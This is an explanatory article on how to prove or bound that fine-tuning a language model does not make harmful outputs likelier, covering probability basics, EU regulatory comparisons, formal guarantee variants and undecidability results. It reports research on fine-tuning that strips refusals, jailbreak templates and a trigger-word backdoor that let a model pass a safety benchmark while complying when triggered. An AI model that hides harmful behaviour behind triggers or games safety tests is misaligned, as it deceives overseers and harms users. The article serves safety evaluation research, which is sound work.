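# Provable guarantees that fine-tuning does not raise the probability of harmful outputs

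## Why would anyone need proof that fine-tuning did not make harmful outputs likelier?

Fine-tuning trains an existing language model further, usually on a small, specialised dataset. Companies fine-tune chat models to write code, answer customers or follow a house style. This changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and so changes the probability of every text it could produce, including harmful texts that are not in the new data. Since 2023, researchers have repeatedly found that models that refused dangerous requests before fine-tuning often comply afterwards. A guarantee against this would be a proof, or a statistical bound with a stated confidence, that the model is no more likely to produce harmful outputs after fine-tuning than before.

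The comparison is between the base model, M0, and the tuned model, M1, which are the same model before and after fine-tuning. M0 is often a chat model already trained to refuse harmful requests, although elsewhere "base model" can mean a raw model without such training. For a given prompt, the disallowed set, D, contains every complete output that counts as harmful. A fixed procedure called the oracle, which might be a word list or a second model acting as judge, determines which outputs those are.

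### How a language model gives an output a probability

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt and the output so far, the model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one. One token is an end marker, which completes the output. The probability of a whole output y for a prompt x is the product of the steps, as Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, write it:

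M(y | x) = M(y₁ | x) × M(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × M(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Suppose someone asks a chat model whether it is safe to mix bleach and ammonia, and consider the output "No.", which consists of the token "No", a full stop and an end marker. If "No" has probability 0.8, the full stop after it 0.5, and the end marker after that 0.9, the output has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36. The end marker is included because "No." followed by an explanation is a different output with its own probability. If "Yes" has probability 0.1 and the later steps are the same, "Yes." has probability 0.045. If that were the only harmful answer, it would account for the whole probability of D. Real disallowed sets are enormous because there are countless ways to word a harmful answer, and the chance that a user sees one is the sum of all their probabilities.

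Users never see these probabilities. The software usually draws each token at random according to its probability. At "temperature 0" it always takes the most likely token, so the same prompt always gives the same answer and no other output appears, however probable it is.

### Why fine-tuning moves outputs that were never in the data

In standard fine-tuning, the developer supplies prompts with target answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as choosing the weight change Δθ that minimises the sum of −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ), where θ is the original weights, sᵢ the standing instructions, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the target answer. The sum covers only the supplied prompts, but the model uses the same weights to answer every prompt, so a change made for one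 also affects the others.

A formula in *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), which builds on work by Ren and Sutherland, describes the leak. After one small training step on prompt x with answer y, the log-probabilities for a different prompt x′ change by roughly

−η · A(x′) · K(x′, x) · G(x, y)

where η is the step size. G holds the push from the training example: which tokens it raises and which it lowers. K measures how similar the two prompts are in terms of the model's gradients (the directions in which training moves the weights), and A converts the result into log-probabilities. When K is far from zero, training on x is in effect training on x′ as well. K also stays fairly stable as training goes on, according to *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025). The formula leaves out terms of order η² and applies directly only to the first token of an answer, so it explains the leak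 without putting a limit on it.

Token probabilities must also sum to 1. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of "No" from 0.8 to 0.5 in the bleach example, other tokens must gain a total of 0.3, and the training objective has no term that controls which ones.

### What researchers have measured

The best-known result is from 2023, on models that are now long outdated. Qi and colleagues spent less than 20 cents on OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to train GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful requests paired with harmful answers. Before and after the training, they gave the model 330 harmful instructions across 11 categories prohibited by Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and had GPT-4 grade the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers graded most harmful rose from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Meta's open model Llama-2-7b-Chat, it rose from 0.3% to 50.0% after five training steps.

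A provider that screens training data might catch those ten examples, so Qi and colleagues wrote ten others with no toxic content, in which the model takes on the identity of an "absolutely obedient agent". Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor the GPT-4 judge flagged any of them, yet fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful answers from 0% to 87.3%. One pass through Alpaca, a widely used set of everyday instructions and answers, also raised the rate, from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7b-Chat. Mixing between 250 and 1,000 safety examples into Alpaca brought the GPT-3.5 figure down to around 20%, still well above the initial 5.5%.

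Later work on benign data reports similar results. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports a higher attack success rate (the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils) for Llama-2 and Mistral models after fine-tuning on maths problems, sentiment labels or code. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised the rate in aligned models from near 0% to as much as 85.7% with only 100 benign examples. A comparison model fine-tuned on the same scale lost only about 10% of its accuracy on science questions, so a developer who monitored only task performance would notice little. They also tested whether a few bad examples were to blame, and found that examples chosen at random, or for conflicting little with the model's safety training, broke refusals about as thoroughly as those chosen for conflicting most. Cleaning the data therefore looks like a weak defence. It looks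 weaker still given other findings collected in *Safety Offset Learning* (2026), which show that misbehaviour can spread well beyond a narrow training task and that traits can pass from model to model through seemingly unrelated data.

Fine-tuning seems to change the model's readiness to comply. *DataShield* (2026) attributes the loss of safety to a general rise in compliance and finds that the model still recognizes harm. Guo and colleagues likewise found that the refusal signal was still present inside the network but was outweighed near the output. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal-style phrase cut attack success by 50% without changing the weights.

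In *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) identified 50 tokens, including "I" and "cannot", that a safety-trained model is more likely to produce on harmful prompts than its base model is. When they raised the scores of those tokens in the base model Qwen2.5-7B, attack success dropped from 33.5% to 0.5%. Suppressing the tokens raised it to 41.5%, and doing either to random tokens had little effect. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained version on maths data mixed with harmful examples. The probability of the 50 tokens on harmful prompts fell during training, and safety fell with it. That last result is a correlation, but together with the intervention it is decent evidence that small shifts in a few next-token probabilities are enough to undo refusals.

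Published models show smaller and less consistent losses of safety. *Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared public checkpoints (saved versions of a model) with the official chat models of their families. In the Llama-3.2-1B family, the mean loss on the paper's safety score was 4.9 points, or about 3.1 points without the raw Llama model, which scored worst and is not a fine-tune of the chat model. Of the seven remaining checkpoints, one was 6.2 points safer than the chat model and another was 14.2 points less safe. The Qwen3-1.7B family showed no mean loss of safety. Han and Takahashi picked well-documented checkpoints of varied kinds, some of them deliberately unsafe, so these averages don't describe public fine-tunes in general. Results vary so much between checkpoints that someone who downloads one learns little from the average and needs a comparison of that particular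 checkpoint with the chat model.

### When training to refuse produces compliance

Fine-tuning can make a model less safe even when its aim is safety. Razin and colleagues found a severe case of this in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common method in which each training example contains a prompt, a preferred answer and a dispreferred one. The training loss depends only on the gap between the log-probabilities of the two answers, and that gap can widen while both answers become less likely. Suppose the preferred answer starts with probability 0.6, the dispreferred one with 0.3 and all other answers combined with 0.1. If training lowers the first two to 0.3 and 0.05, their ratio grows from 2 to 6 and the loss falls, but the combined probability of all other answers rises from 0.1 to 0.65.

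Razin and colleagues call a fall in the probability of preferred answers "likelihood displacement". In their smallest experiment, they trained OLMo-1B on a single prompt to prefer the one-word answer "No" over "Never". The probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest point, on average over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. They attribute this to the way the model represents each token as a vector. DPO raises the probability of tokens whose vectors line up with the difference between the vectors of the preferred and dispreferred tokens. "No" and "Never" share most of their meaning, so subtracting one from the other removes much of that meaning, and the remainder can point towards unrelated or opposite words.

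The same thing happened with real refusals. Razin and colleagues had two chat models write two answers each to a set of unsafe prompts, marked refusals as preferred, and trained on the pairs. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers were refusals, as in the "No" and "Never" example. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar drops on prompts held back from training. Training on only the 5% of pairs whose answers differed most, by a measure based on the model's internal representations, prevented the drop. The original training was meant to encourage refusals and its loss fell as expected, so neither its goal nor its loss revealed that the models would refuse less often.

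### Who needs a comparison with a reference model

The most obvious user of such a proof is a provider about to replace one checkpoint with another. It has already evaluated the old version and judged it acceptable. Asking whether the new version is worse is narrower than asking whether it is safe, and doesn't require deciding how much harm is tolerable in absolute terms. Organisations that load other people's fine-tunes, the setting of Han and Takahashi's audit, face the same question without knowing how the model was made.

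European regulation has given the comparison a formal role. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter, which the European Commission describes as relevant only to the few providers of the most advanced models, defines a category of "similarly safe or safer" models. A provider first needs a safe reference model. This must have been on the market before the chapter's publication, or have gone through the full risk assessment with an acceptable result and a report to the EU's AI Office. The provider must also know the reference model well enough, and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. A second model then qualifies, for one systemic risk at a time (cyber offence, for example), if three conditions hold:

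1. The provider does not reasonably foresee any materially different risk scenario for it.
2. Its scores on relevant lightweight benchmarks are all lower than or equal to those of the reference model, "within a negligible margin of error". Minor capability gains that do not materially increase the risk are allowed.
3. There are no known differences, in capabilities, propensities or safety mitigations for instance, that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reasonable grounds to believe that it has increased.

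The provider has to allow for uncertainty with "a sufficiently wide safety margin". If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or to complete the assessments it skipped.

The category exempts a provider from commissioning independent external evaluations for the risk in question. The Future of Life Institute's web edition of the chapter, *Safety & Security Chapter*, lists other exemptions, including from giving outside evaluators free access after release and from publishing a summary of the model's report. In return, the provider must justify the classification to the AI Office. The glossary counts fine-tuned variants as versions of a model and makes these comparisons between single versions, so the scheme can cover a comparison between a base model and its fine-tuned successor.

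None of these conditions guarantees anything about output probabilities. The benchmark condition counts lower scores as safer, which makes sense for tests of dangerous capability but much less for tests of refusal. A fine-tuned model that lost its refusals and gained no new skills could pass it. Only the last condition could then disqualify the model, and it covers known differences and reasonable grounds for suspicion, so the outcome depends heavily on how hard the provider looked. A proof that M1 gives disallowed outputs no more probability than M0 would be strong evidence on that point, but the Code does not require one. At most, it lists techniques for "high-assurance quantitative safety guarantees" among its examples of safety mitigations.

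### Test results, statistical bounds and sound bounds

All the measurements above are test results, which record what a model did on particular prompts under particular settings. Qi and colleagues ran their benchmark at temperature 0, so each instruction produced one answer and the benchmark did not record the probability of any other. They also showed how to fool such a test by training GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with harmful requests that ended in three trigger words and to refuse the rest. The model scored 4.2% on the plain benchmark and 63.3% with the trigger added.

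A test can also miss damage that nobody is hiding. In *CANARY*, Parekh (2026) mixed harmful medical advice into a small model's training data and checked the model's answers to 30 prompts. The answers did not reveal the damage until 7.5% of the data was harmful, although a shift in the model's internal states was detectable at 1%.

A statistical bound uses a random sample to put an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers, at a stated confidence level. Suppose an evaluator draws 30 prompts at random, samples one answer to each and finds nothing harmful. With 95% confidence, the true rate of harmful answers is below about 9.5%, because a model with that rate would produce 30 clean answers only 5% of the time (0.905³⁰ ≈ 0.05). That limit is weak, but 3,000 clean answers would lower it to about 0.1%. The confidence level accounts for the chance of an unlucky sample, but it no longer applies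 if users send different kinds of prompts from those sampled.

A sound bound is certain to be correct, given the oracle, so it needs no confidence level. Suppose a program lists possible answers to one prompt until their probabilities add up to 0.93, and the oracle marks answers with a total probability of 0.02 as disallowed. The unexamined 0.07 could be entirely harmless or entirely harmful, so the probability of D lies between 0.02 and 0.09. Proving that the tuned model is no worse on that prompt requires its upper limit to be no higher than the base model's lower limit. If the tuned model's range is 0.02 to 0.09 and the base model's is 0.03 to 0.05, the question is still open. A longer search that brings the tuned model's upper limit down to 0.03 would complete the proof for that prompt only.

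## What exactly would such a guarantee say?

A guarantee for one prompt could compare the combined probability of all harmful outputs, or it could compare the outputs one at a time. The two can disagree. Suppose a prompt has only three possible outputs:

| Output | Base model (M0) | Tuned model (M1) | Ratio M1/M0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful output A | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.5 |
| Harmful output B | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.125 |
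| Safe output | 0.90 | 0.96 | 1.07 |

Users of the tuned model see a harmful output 4% of the time instead of 10%, yet output A has become 1.5 times as likely. Whether the model passes depends on which of four requirements the guarantee imposes:

1. The stringwise comparison requires M1(w) ≤ M0(w) for every single output w in D. It fails, because A rose from 0.02 to 0.03.
2. The total comparison requires M1(D) ≤ M0(D), where M(D) is the summed probability of all outputs in D. It holds, because 0.04 is less than 0.10.
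3. The ratio bound requires M1(w) ≤ C·M0(w) for every w in D and a fixed constant C. It holds if C is at least 1.5.
4. The additive version requires M1(D) ≤ M0(D) + δ, where the margin δ is the increase in harmful probability that the guarantee tolerates. It holds even with δ = 0.

### How the four versions relate

Summing the stringwise inequality over all of D gives the total comparison, which implies the additive version for any margin. The stringwise comparison is the ratio bound with C = 1. For a larger C, summing the ratio bound over D gives M1(D) ≤ C·M0(D), which is an additive guarantee with margin (C − 1)·M0(D). In the example, a ratio bound of 1.5 limits the tuned model's harmful total to 0.15, and the actual total is 0.04.

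The reverse implications do not hold. If the base model never gives a certain harmful output and the tuned model gives it once in a thousand answers, no constant C is large enough, even if the tuned model never gives any other harmful output. Neural language models normally give every token a probability above zero. If output length is also capped, some C always exists, so only its size is informative.

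The stringwise comparison is equivalent to the total comparison for every subset of D, so it still holds if someone later decides that only part of D matters. If A is a working recipe for a nerve agent and B is a crude insult, a lower total does not make up for a higher probability of A. A developer can get some of the same protection more easily by dividing D into categories and requiring the total comparison in each. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) does this for model updates in general. It sets a tolerance in advance for each of a fixed set of "slices", such as tasks, languages or customer groups. The old model stays in service unless the new one passes on every slice.

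Statistical comparisons need a margin because no finite sample can distinguish a harmful rate equal to the base model's from one very slightly above it. Even with a margin, finding no significant harm doesn't show that any harm is within the margin. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a new model whose true score has dropped by 0.20, a margin of 0.05 and a standard error of 0.10. A rule that releases the model unless the drop is significantly larger than the margin would release it 55.8% of the time, compared with about 0.08% for a rule that requires evidence that the drop is within the margin. Noisier tests make the first rule easier to pass, which gives test designers an incentive to make their tests less precise.

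### Why the comparison needs a restricted set

The requirement M1(w) ≤ M0(w) makes sense only on a restricted set D of outputs, so the guarantee has to define which outputs count as harmful. If the requirement covered every possible output, only an unchanged model could meet it. Both models' probabilities sum to 1, so the differences M0(w) − M1(w) would sum to 0. None of the differences could be negative, and non-negative numbers that sum to 0 must all be 0, so M1(w) would equal M0(w) for every w. Restricting the requirement to D avoids this because any probability D loses can go to outputs outside it.

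The proof needs both sums to equal 1. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), which presents a tool for bounding the probability that a model breaks a rule, shows that they do whenever generation ends with probability 1. A length cap ensures this. Without that condition, a tuned model that looped forever half the time could halve the probability of every finite output, and so pass the comparison on all of them despite being useless.

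Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, face the same problem when they count changed decisions instead of probabilities. One of their updates changed 23.7% of decisions on the 8.9% of traffic it was aimed at. That is 2.1% of all decisions, so the update would fail any overall limit below 2.1% even if it changed nothing else. Their certificate therefore covers only the traffic outside a region that the developer declares before training, by publishing a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of the region's definition. Regulators increasingly accept changes declared in advance, and Usama and Qadir cite the EU's AI Act and the US rules for medical devices as examples. D must also be declared before training, because a developer who could choose it after seeing the tuned model could pick exactly the outputs that had become less likely.

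### From single outputs to sets of outputs

A bound on the ratio for each single output also holds for every set of outputs, as Chistikov, Kiefer and colleagues (2022) prove in *The Big-O Problem* (Proposition 3.2). Let r be the largest ratio M1(w)/M0(w) for any single output w. Then M1(w) ≤ r·M0(w) for each w, and adding up these inequalities over any set E gives M1(E) ≤ r·M0(E). Since a single output is a set of one, the largest ratio over sets is exactly r. In the example, the sets {A}, {B} and {A, B} have ratios of 1.5, 0.125 and 0.4.

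Differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data, uses the same kind of ratio bound. It requires that changing one person's record multiply the probability of any set of results by at most e^ε, for a chosen ε. Chistikov and colleagues point out that the smallest workable C is this e^ε. The logarithm of the smallest C is called the maximum divergence, or Rényi divergence of infinite order. For a countable set of outcomes, *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) gives it as ln sup P(x)/Q(x), the logarithm of the largest single-outcome ratio, and *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) defines differential privacy as the requirement that this divergence be at most ε. In the example it is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. Differential privacy limits the ratio in both directions, whereas a guarantee about harm needs to limit only increases. Near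 access-freeness, a standard for copyright, uses similar ratios. The better-known KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio, so it can stay small even when a rare output becomes far more likely.

If a ratio bound holds for all outputs, nobody has to define D, because whichever outputs turn out to be harmful, their total probability has grown by a factor of at most C. But C limits useful changes just as much. Fine-tuning that raises the probability of the right answer to a question from one in a million to one in two needs a C of at least 500,000. Small changes also compound, so if each of 500 tokens becomes 1% likelier, the whole output becomes about 145 times as likely. If output length is unlimited, there may be no such C, and Chistikov and colleagues show that no algorithm can always determine whether there is one, even for simple finite-state models.

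### Which prompts, what length, which settings

All the inequalities above concern a single prompt, as does some published work. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026), for example, defines the harmful probability for one fixed prompt. A developer will usually want a guarantee that holds either on average over many prompts or for every prompt.

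The average probability of harmful output can fall even when the probability for one prompt rises sharply. Suppose the base model has a harmful probability of 0.02 on each of 100 prompts. The tuned model lowers it to 0.01 on 99 of them and raises it to 0.90 on the last. The average falls from 0.02 to 0.0189, but anyone who finds the last prompt gets a harmful answer nine times in ten. Claims about the average are also easy to confuse with claims about every prompt. A theorem in *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) has the additive form. It compares a model that receives a safety classifier's verdict as advice with one that the classifier controls directly, and limits the extra risk "for every" input. But its margin includes the average rate at which the advised model disregarded harmful verdicts in a test, so the limit holds for each input only if that rate is the same for all of them.

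Covering every prompt would remove the problem, but there are far too many prompts to cover. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁵¹ prompts of just ten tokens. A compromise is to take the worst prompt that an attacker finds in a limited number of tries. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) does this for several open chat models, estimating the probability of harmful output on 100 harmful requests, first as written and then with the most effective of 18 jailbreak templates (wordings designed to get past refusals). On the plain requests, the probability was 0.211 for Mistral-7B and only 0.004 for Qwen2.5-7B. With the templates, it was 0.782 for Mistral and 0.907 for Qwen, so the ranking reversed. These are separate models, but the same reversal could happen between a base model and its fine-tuned successor.

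A length cap makes the set of possible outputs finite and the sums manageable, but it leaves out any harm that comes after the cap. Wadhwa and colleagues cap responses at 16 or 32 tokens in their experiments, which is enough for an email address or a line of code but would miss harmful content that follows a 40-token disclaimer. If fine-tuning makes answers more long-winded, harmful content can be pushed beyond the cap, making the tuned model appear safer than the base model even though its full answers are no better.

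Decoding settings can also change whether fine-tuning raises the probability of harmful outputs. Wadhwa and colleagues verify the raw probabilities, which correspond to sampling at temperature 1. Suppose the base model has a safe one-token answer with probability 0.55 and a harmful one with 0.45, while the tuned model has a harmful one with 0.40 and two safe ones with 0.30 each. At temperature 1, fine-tuning lowers the probability of a harmful answer from 0.45 to 0.40. At temperature 0, it raises that probability from 0 to 1, because each model always gives its most likely answer.

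### How to specify the disallowed set

D has to be a set of outputs, because a harmful prompt often gets a harmless answer. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) built a dataset of 41,944 prompts and responses from seven open models, and labeled the harmfulness of each prompt and response separately. The two labels agreed on only 50.46% of pairs.

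The simplest D is a finite list of complete outputs. Anyone with access to both models' token probabilities can check all four versions of the guarantee on it by arithmetic. But a list leaves out any rewording that nobody thought to include.

A regular language is any set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise while reading from left to right, such as all outputs containing a word from a blacklist. The set can be infinite, but its description is finite and explicit, so an algorithm can combine it with a finite-state model and reason about all the outputs together. In their privacy test, Wadhwa and colleagues count a response as a violation if it contains any of 3,294 email addresses from the Enron corpus, a public collection of company emails.

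Most harm has no such description, so D has to be defined by a black-box oracle, such as a classifier or a second language model. An oracle can judge any output it is given, but it provides no efficient way to find the outputs it would reject, and its mistakes become part of D. Wadhwa and colleagues require the oracle to be deterministic and to take only the response as input. Nazeri and colleagues also allow human moderators, but people may judge the same answer differently on different days, in which case they do not define a fixed set.

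### When a harmful opening stays harmful

Many methods assume that harm is prefix-closed, meaning that once an opening is harmful, every continuation of it is harmful too. Strictly, the harmless outputs are the ones closed under taking prefixes. Nazeri and colleagues build this assumption into their definition of D. The idea comes from formal verification, where a safety property forbids some bad event. Any violation of such a property can be identified from a finite part of a system's history, as *Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) explains. *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) describes a violation as irremediable, meaning that nothing that happens afterwards can correct it.

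Under this assumption, once the oracle rejects an opening, all of that opening's probability counts as harmful and nobody has to examine the continuations. This works because, as long as generation always ends, the probabilities of the complete outputs that share an opening add up to the probability of that opening. In a toy example from Wadhwa and colleagues, a model suggests terminal commands, and any answer containing "rm" (delete) or "chmod" (change permissions) breaks the rules. Their standard search runs the model eight times and shows that the harmful probability is at least 0.09. Counting the two commands as soon as they appear raises this lower bound to 0.17 and takes five runs instead of eight.

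If harm is prefix-closed, we can also use a comparison stricter than the total one but looser than the stringwise one. Every harmful output then begins with exactly one shortest harmful opening. If M1 gives none of these openings a higher probability than M0 does, summing over them gives M1(D) ≤ M0(D). This comparison does not restrict how the text continues after the opening.

Some oracles are prefix-closed by design. In their toxicity test, Wadhwa and colleagues count a response as toxic if any opening of it scores at least 0.5 on the Detoxify classifier. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard model that monitors answers as they appear and never reverses an unsafe verdict. If the answering model refuses at first but then gives the dangerous procedure anyway, the answer is unsafe from the point where the procedure begins.

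Real harm does not always work like this. An answer may state a dangerous myth in its first sentence and debunk it in the second. *FreoStream* (2026) reports that guards that judge unfinished text often block sensitive but harmless answers because they lack the later tokens. *SentGuard* (2026) measures these false alarms separately from errors on complete responses, since one wrong verdict at any point is enough to stop a safe answer. Harm by omission also breaks the assumption. Advice about a suspected overdose that never mentions emergency services is harmful only once it ends, because one more sentence could have fixed it.

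Some models can also retract text they have already generated. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) trains a model to produce a special reset token after an unsafe start and then begin again. The software discards everything up to that token before the user sees the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) proposes a more efficient version in which the model specifies the type of violation and how far to go back. For such models, D should refer to the text that reaches the user, unless the weights are public, because then anyone can read the discarded text too.

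A prefix-closed oracle errs only by flagging too much, but this can hide a rise in harm when the guarantee compares total probabilities, because it inflates the base model's total too. Suppose the oracle flags outputs with a combined probability of 0.30 in the base model, nearly all of them debunked myths, with only 0.01 truly harmful. In the tuned model it flags 0.20, all of it truly harmful. The flagged total has fallen, so the guarantee holds, yet real harm has risen twentyfold. Only the stringwise comparison avoids this problem, because if it holds on the flagged set, it also holds on every subset, including the truly harmful outputs.

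### What a safety case needs

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The total comparison, applied separately to each category of harm, is probably the right one for most safety cases because it tracks how often users see each kind of harm. The stringwise comparison is too strict to be practical. Fine-tuning a model to use British spelling does no damage, but it fails this comparison because it makes every harmful output containing "colour" more likely.

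For rare and severe harms, a limit on the ratio of the two totals makes more sense than a fixed margin. If the base model gives a catastrophic answer to one request in a million, a margin of 0.001 allows the tuned model to give one to about 1,001 in a million.

Whichever version a developer proves, it is only as reassuring as the base model. Wadhwa and colleagues tested Llama-3.3-70B on 300 prompts that paired a toxic opening with instructions to misbehave, and found that on average at least 76% of its output probability was toxic. A fine-tuned version at 75% could pass a total comparison on those prompts. A safety case therefore also needs to show that M0(D) is acceptably low, which no comparison can do. Under the EU's Code of Practice, providers must write and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk, and a full assessment applies those criteria to the model itself rather than comparing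 it with another. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives the example of a developer who trains three sizes of a model at once, demonstrates that one is safe, and applies similar mitigations to another. If the first demonstration is wrong, the later comparison will rest on the same error.

A probability of harm that was acceptable can also become unacceptable as usage grows. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, notes that accident risks such as bad health advice are likely to scale with the number of users. A tuned model that is no more likely to give a harmful answer but has ten times the users can cause ten times the accidents.

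The baseline can also drift if a developer compares each version only with its predecessor, because the tolerances accumulate. Ten updates that each stay within a ratio of 1.2 can together multiply the probability of harmful outputs by 6.2, and ten that each stay within a margin of 0.01 can add 0.10 to it. GovAI describes a similar "boiling frog" effect among companies that measure their risks against competitors' models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns that when the baseline includes the riskiest models already available, each new model can look incrementally safe while the cumulative risk becomes unacceptable. Usama and Qadir deal with drift by combining the certificates for successive updates into one limit on lifetime change. A simpler remedy is to keep the original reference model and compare every later version with it, so that the tolerance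 applies only once.

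## Can the comparison always be decided for finite-state models?

We can check the stringwise comparison with arithmetic if D is a finite list, but an infinite D requires an algorithm that decides the comparison for all of D in finitely many steps. No algorithm can do this for every pair of finite-state models, even though these are the simplest language models with hidden state. Most looser versions of the comparison are also undecidable, but it is easy to check whether two models are exactly equal.

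### A language model with two states

A labelled Markov chain generates text by moving between a fixed number of states. At each step, it randomly either emits a symbol and moves to a next state, or stops. The chain below has two states, starts in state 1 and can emit the symbols a and b.

| Current state | Emit a, go to 1 | Emit a, go to 2 | Emit b, go to 2 | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
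| 2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

Three paths produce the output "aa". The chain can stay in state 1 throughout (1/2 × 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/16), move to state 2 on the second a (1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/16), or move there on the first (1/4 × 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/32). The probability of "aa" is the sum, 5/32.

Long strings can have too many paths to list, so it is quicker to track the probability of having emitted the text so far and being in each state. This starts as (1, 0), becomes (1/2, 1/4) after "a" and (1/4, 3/16) after "aa". Multiplying the last pair by the stopping probabilities gives 1/4 × 1/4 + 3/16 × 1/2 = 5/32 again. In matrix form, the probability of a string w = w₁…wₙ is

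M(w) = α · T(w₁) · T(w₂) · … · T(wₙ) · η

where α lists the starting probabilities, T(a) holds the transition probabilities for the symbol a, and η lists the stopping probabilities. A weighted automaton is any machine that follows this formula, whether or not its numbers are probabilities.

Labelled Markov chains are often called hidden Markov models. Kiefer (2018) lists speech recognition and gene finding among their uses in *On Computing the Total Variation Distance of Hidden Markov Models*. The state is hidden because seeing "a" does not reveal whether the chain is now in state 1 or state 2. The next symbol is b with probability 1/12 after "a" and 3/28 after "aa", so the prediction depends on more than the last symbol, as it does in a neural language model. These chains are a natural first test for a comparison algorithm because their probabilities are exact fractions and anyone can write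 out the whole model. An algorithm that fails on them also fails on any richer class that includes them.

A probabilistic automaton reads a string instead of writing one. For each state and each symbol it reads, the probabilities of the possible next states add up to 1. The value A(w) of an automaton A is the probability that it is in an accepting state after reading w. *When are Emptiness and Containment Decidable for Probabilistic Automata?* (Daviaud, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2018) gives an example. On reading a in its start state, the automaton stays there with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves to a permanent rejecting state. On reading b in the start state, it moves to a permanent accepting state. The strings "b", "ab" and "aab" therefore have values 1, 1/2 and 1/4. Unlike the probabilities of a generator's outputs, these values need not sum to 1.

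### Emptiness and containment

The emptiness problem is to decide whether A(w) ≤ 1/2 for every string w, which means that the set of strings with a value above 1/2 is empty. The containment problem is to decide whether A(w) ≤ B(w) for every w, given two automata A and B. Containment is at least as hard, because emptiness is the special case in which B accepts every string with probability 1/2.

Both problems are undecidable, which means that no algorithm gives the right answer for every input in finite time. According to Rote's history of the proofs, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable* (2024), Masakazu Nasu and Namio Honda proved this for emptiness in 1969, although the proof is usually attributed to a 1971 book by Azaria Paz.

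Limiting the number of states to seven does not make the problem decidable. A second paper by Rote, *Probabilistic Finite Automaton Emptiness is Undecidable for a Fixed Automaton* (2024), constructs a seven-state automaton in which only the starting probabilities vary. Even for this automaton, no algorithm can tell from the starting probabilities whether some string has a value above 1/7. (The choice of threshold does not affect whether the general problem is decidable.) A prompt has a similar role in a language model, since it leaves the weights alone and changes the state in which the answer begins. There is therefore little reason to expect the question to get easier if the two models are fixed and only the prompt varies.

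### How a product of matrices can encode a computation

Seven states can be enough for a machine to carry out an arbitrary computation, because its probabilities are fractions. A fraction can have any number of digits, so the probabilities can store an unlimited amount of information.

Consider an automaton that reads 0s and 1s and has two states, one accepting and one non-accepting. On each symbol it flips a fair coin. On tails, it stays where it is. On heads, it moves to the accepting state if the symbol is 1 and to the non-accepting state if it is 0. Let x be the probability that it is in the accepting state. Reading a 0 changes x to x/2, and reading a 1 changes it to x/2 + 1/2. In binary, each update inserts the new symbol directly after the point. Starting from x = 0, the input 0, 1, 1 produces 0, then 0.1, then 0.11. After any input, the binary digits of x after the point are the symbols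 read so far, in reverse order.

This allows an automaton to test candidate solutions to Post's correspondence problem. The problem is to decide, given a list of word pairs, whether some sequence of pairs, with repeats allowed, spells the same text on both sides. For the pairs (0, 01) and (11, 1), the answer is yes, because using the first and then the second gives 011 on both sides. The problem is undecidable, even for lists of five pairs, because a list can be built so that any solution is a transcript of a given program running until it halts, and no algorithm can always determine whether a program halts.

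To turn the puzzle into an emptiness problem, let the automaton's input be a sequence of pair numbers. One two-state machine stores the left-hand text as a binary fraction φ, and another stores the right-hand text as ψ. Running two machines side by side and accepting only if both accept gives the product of their probabilities, and swapping accepting with non-accepting states turns a probability p into 1 − p. Rote presents a mixture of three such combinations:

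½φψ + ¼(1 − φ²) + ¼(1 − ψ²) = ½ − ¼(φ − ψ)²

The result is 1/2 when the two texts match and less than 1/2 otherwise. Since 0.1 and 0.10 are the same number, the construction adds a 1 after every digit so that no text ends in 0. It also changes the threshold to 1/4 and adds a tiny extra probability that lifts solutions just above the threshold. An algorithm for emptiness would then solve every correspondence puzzle, which no algorithm can do.

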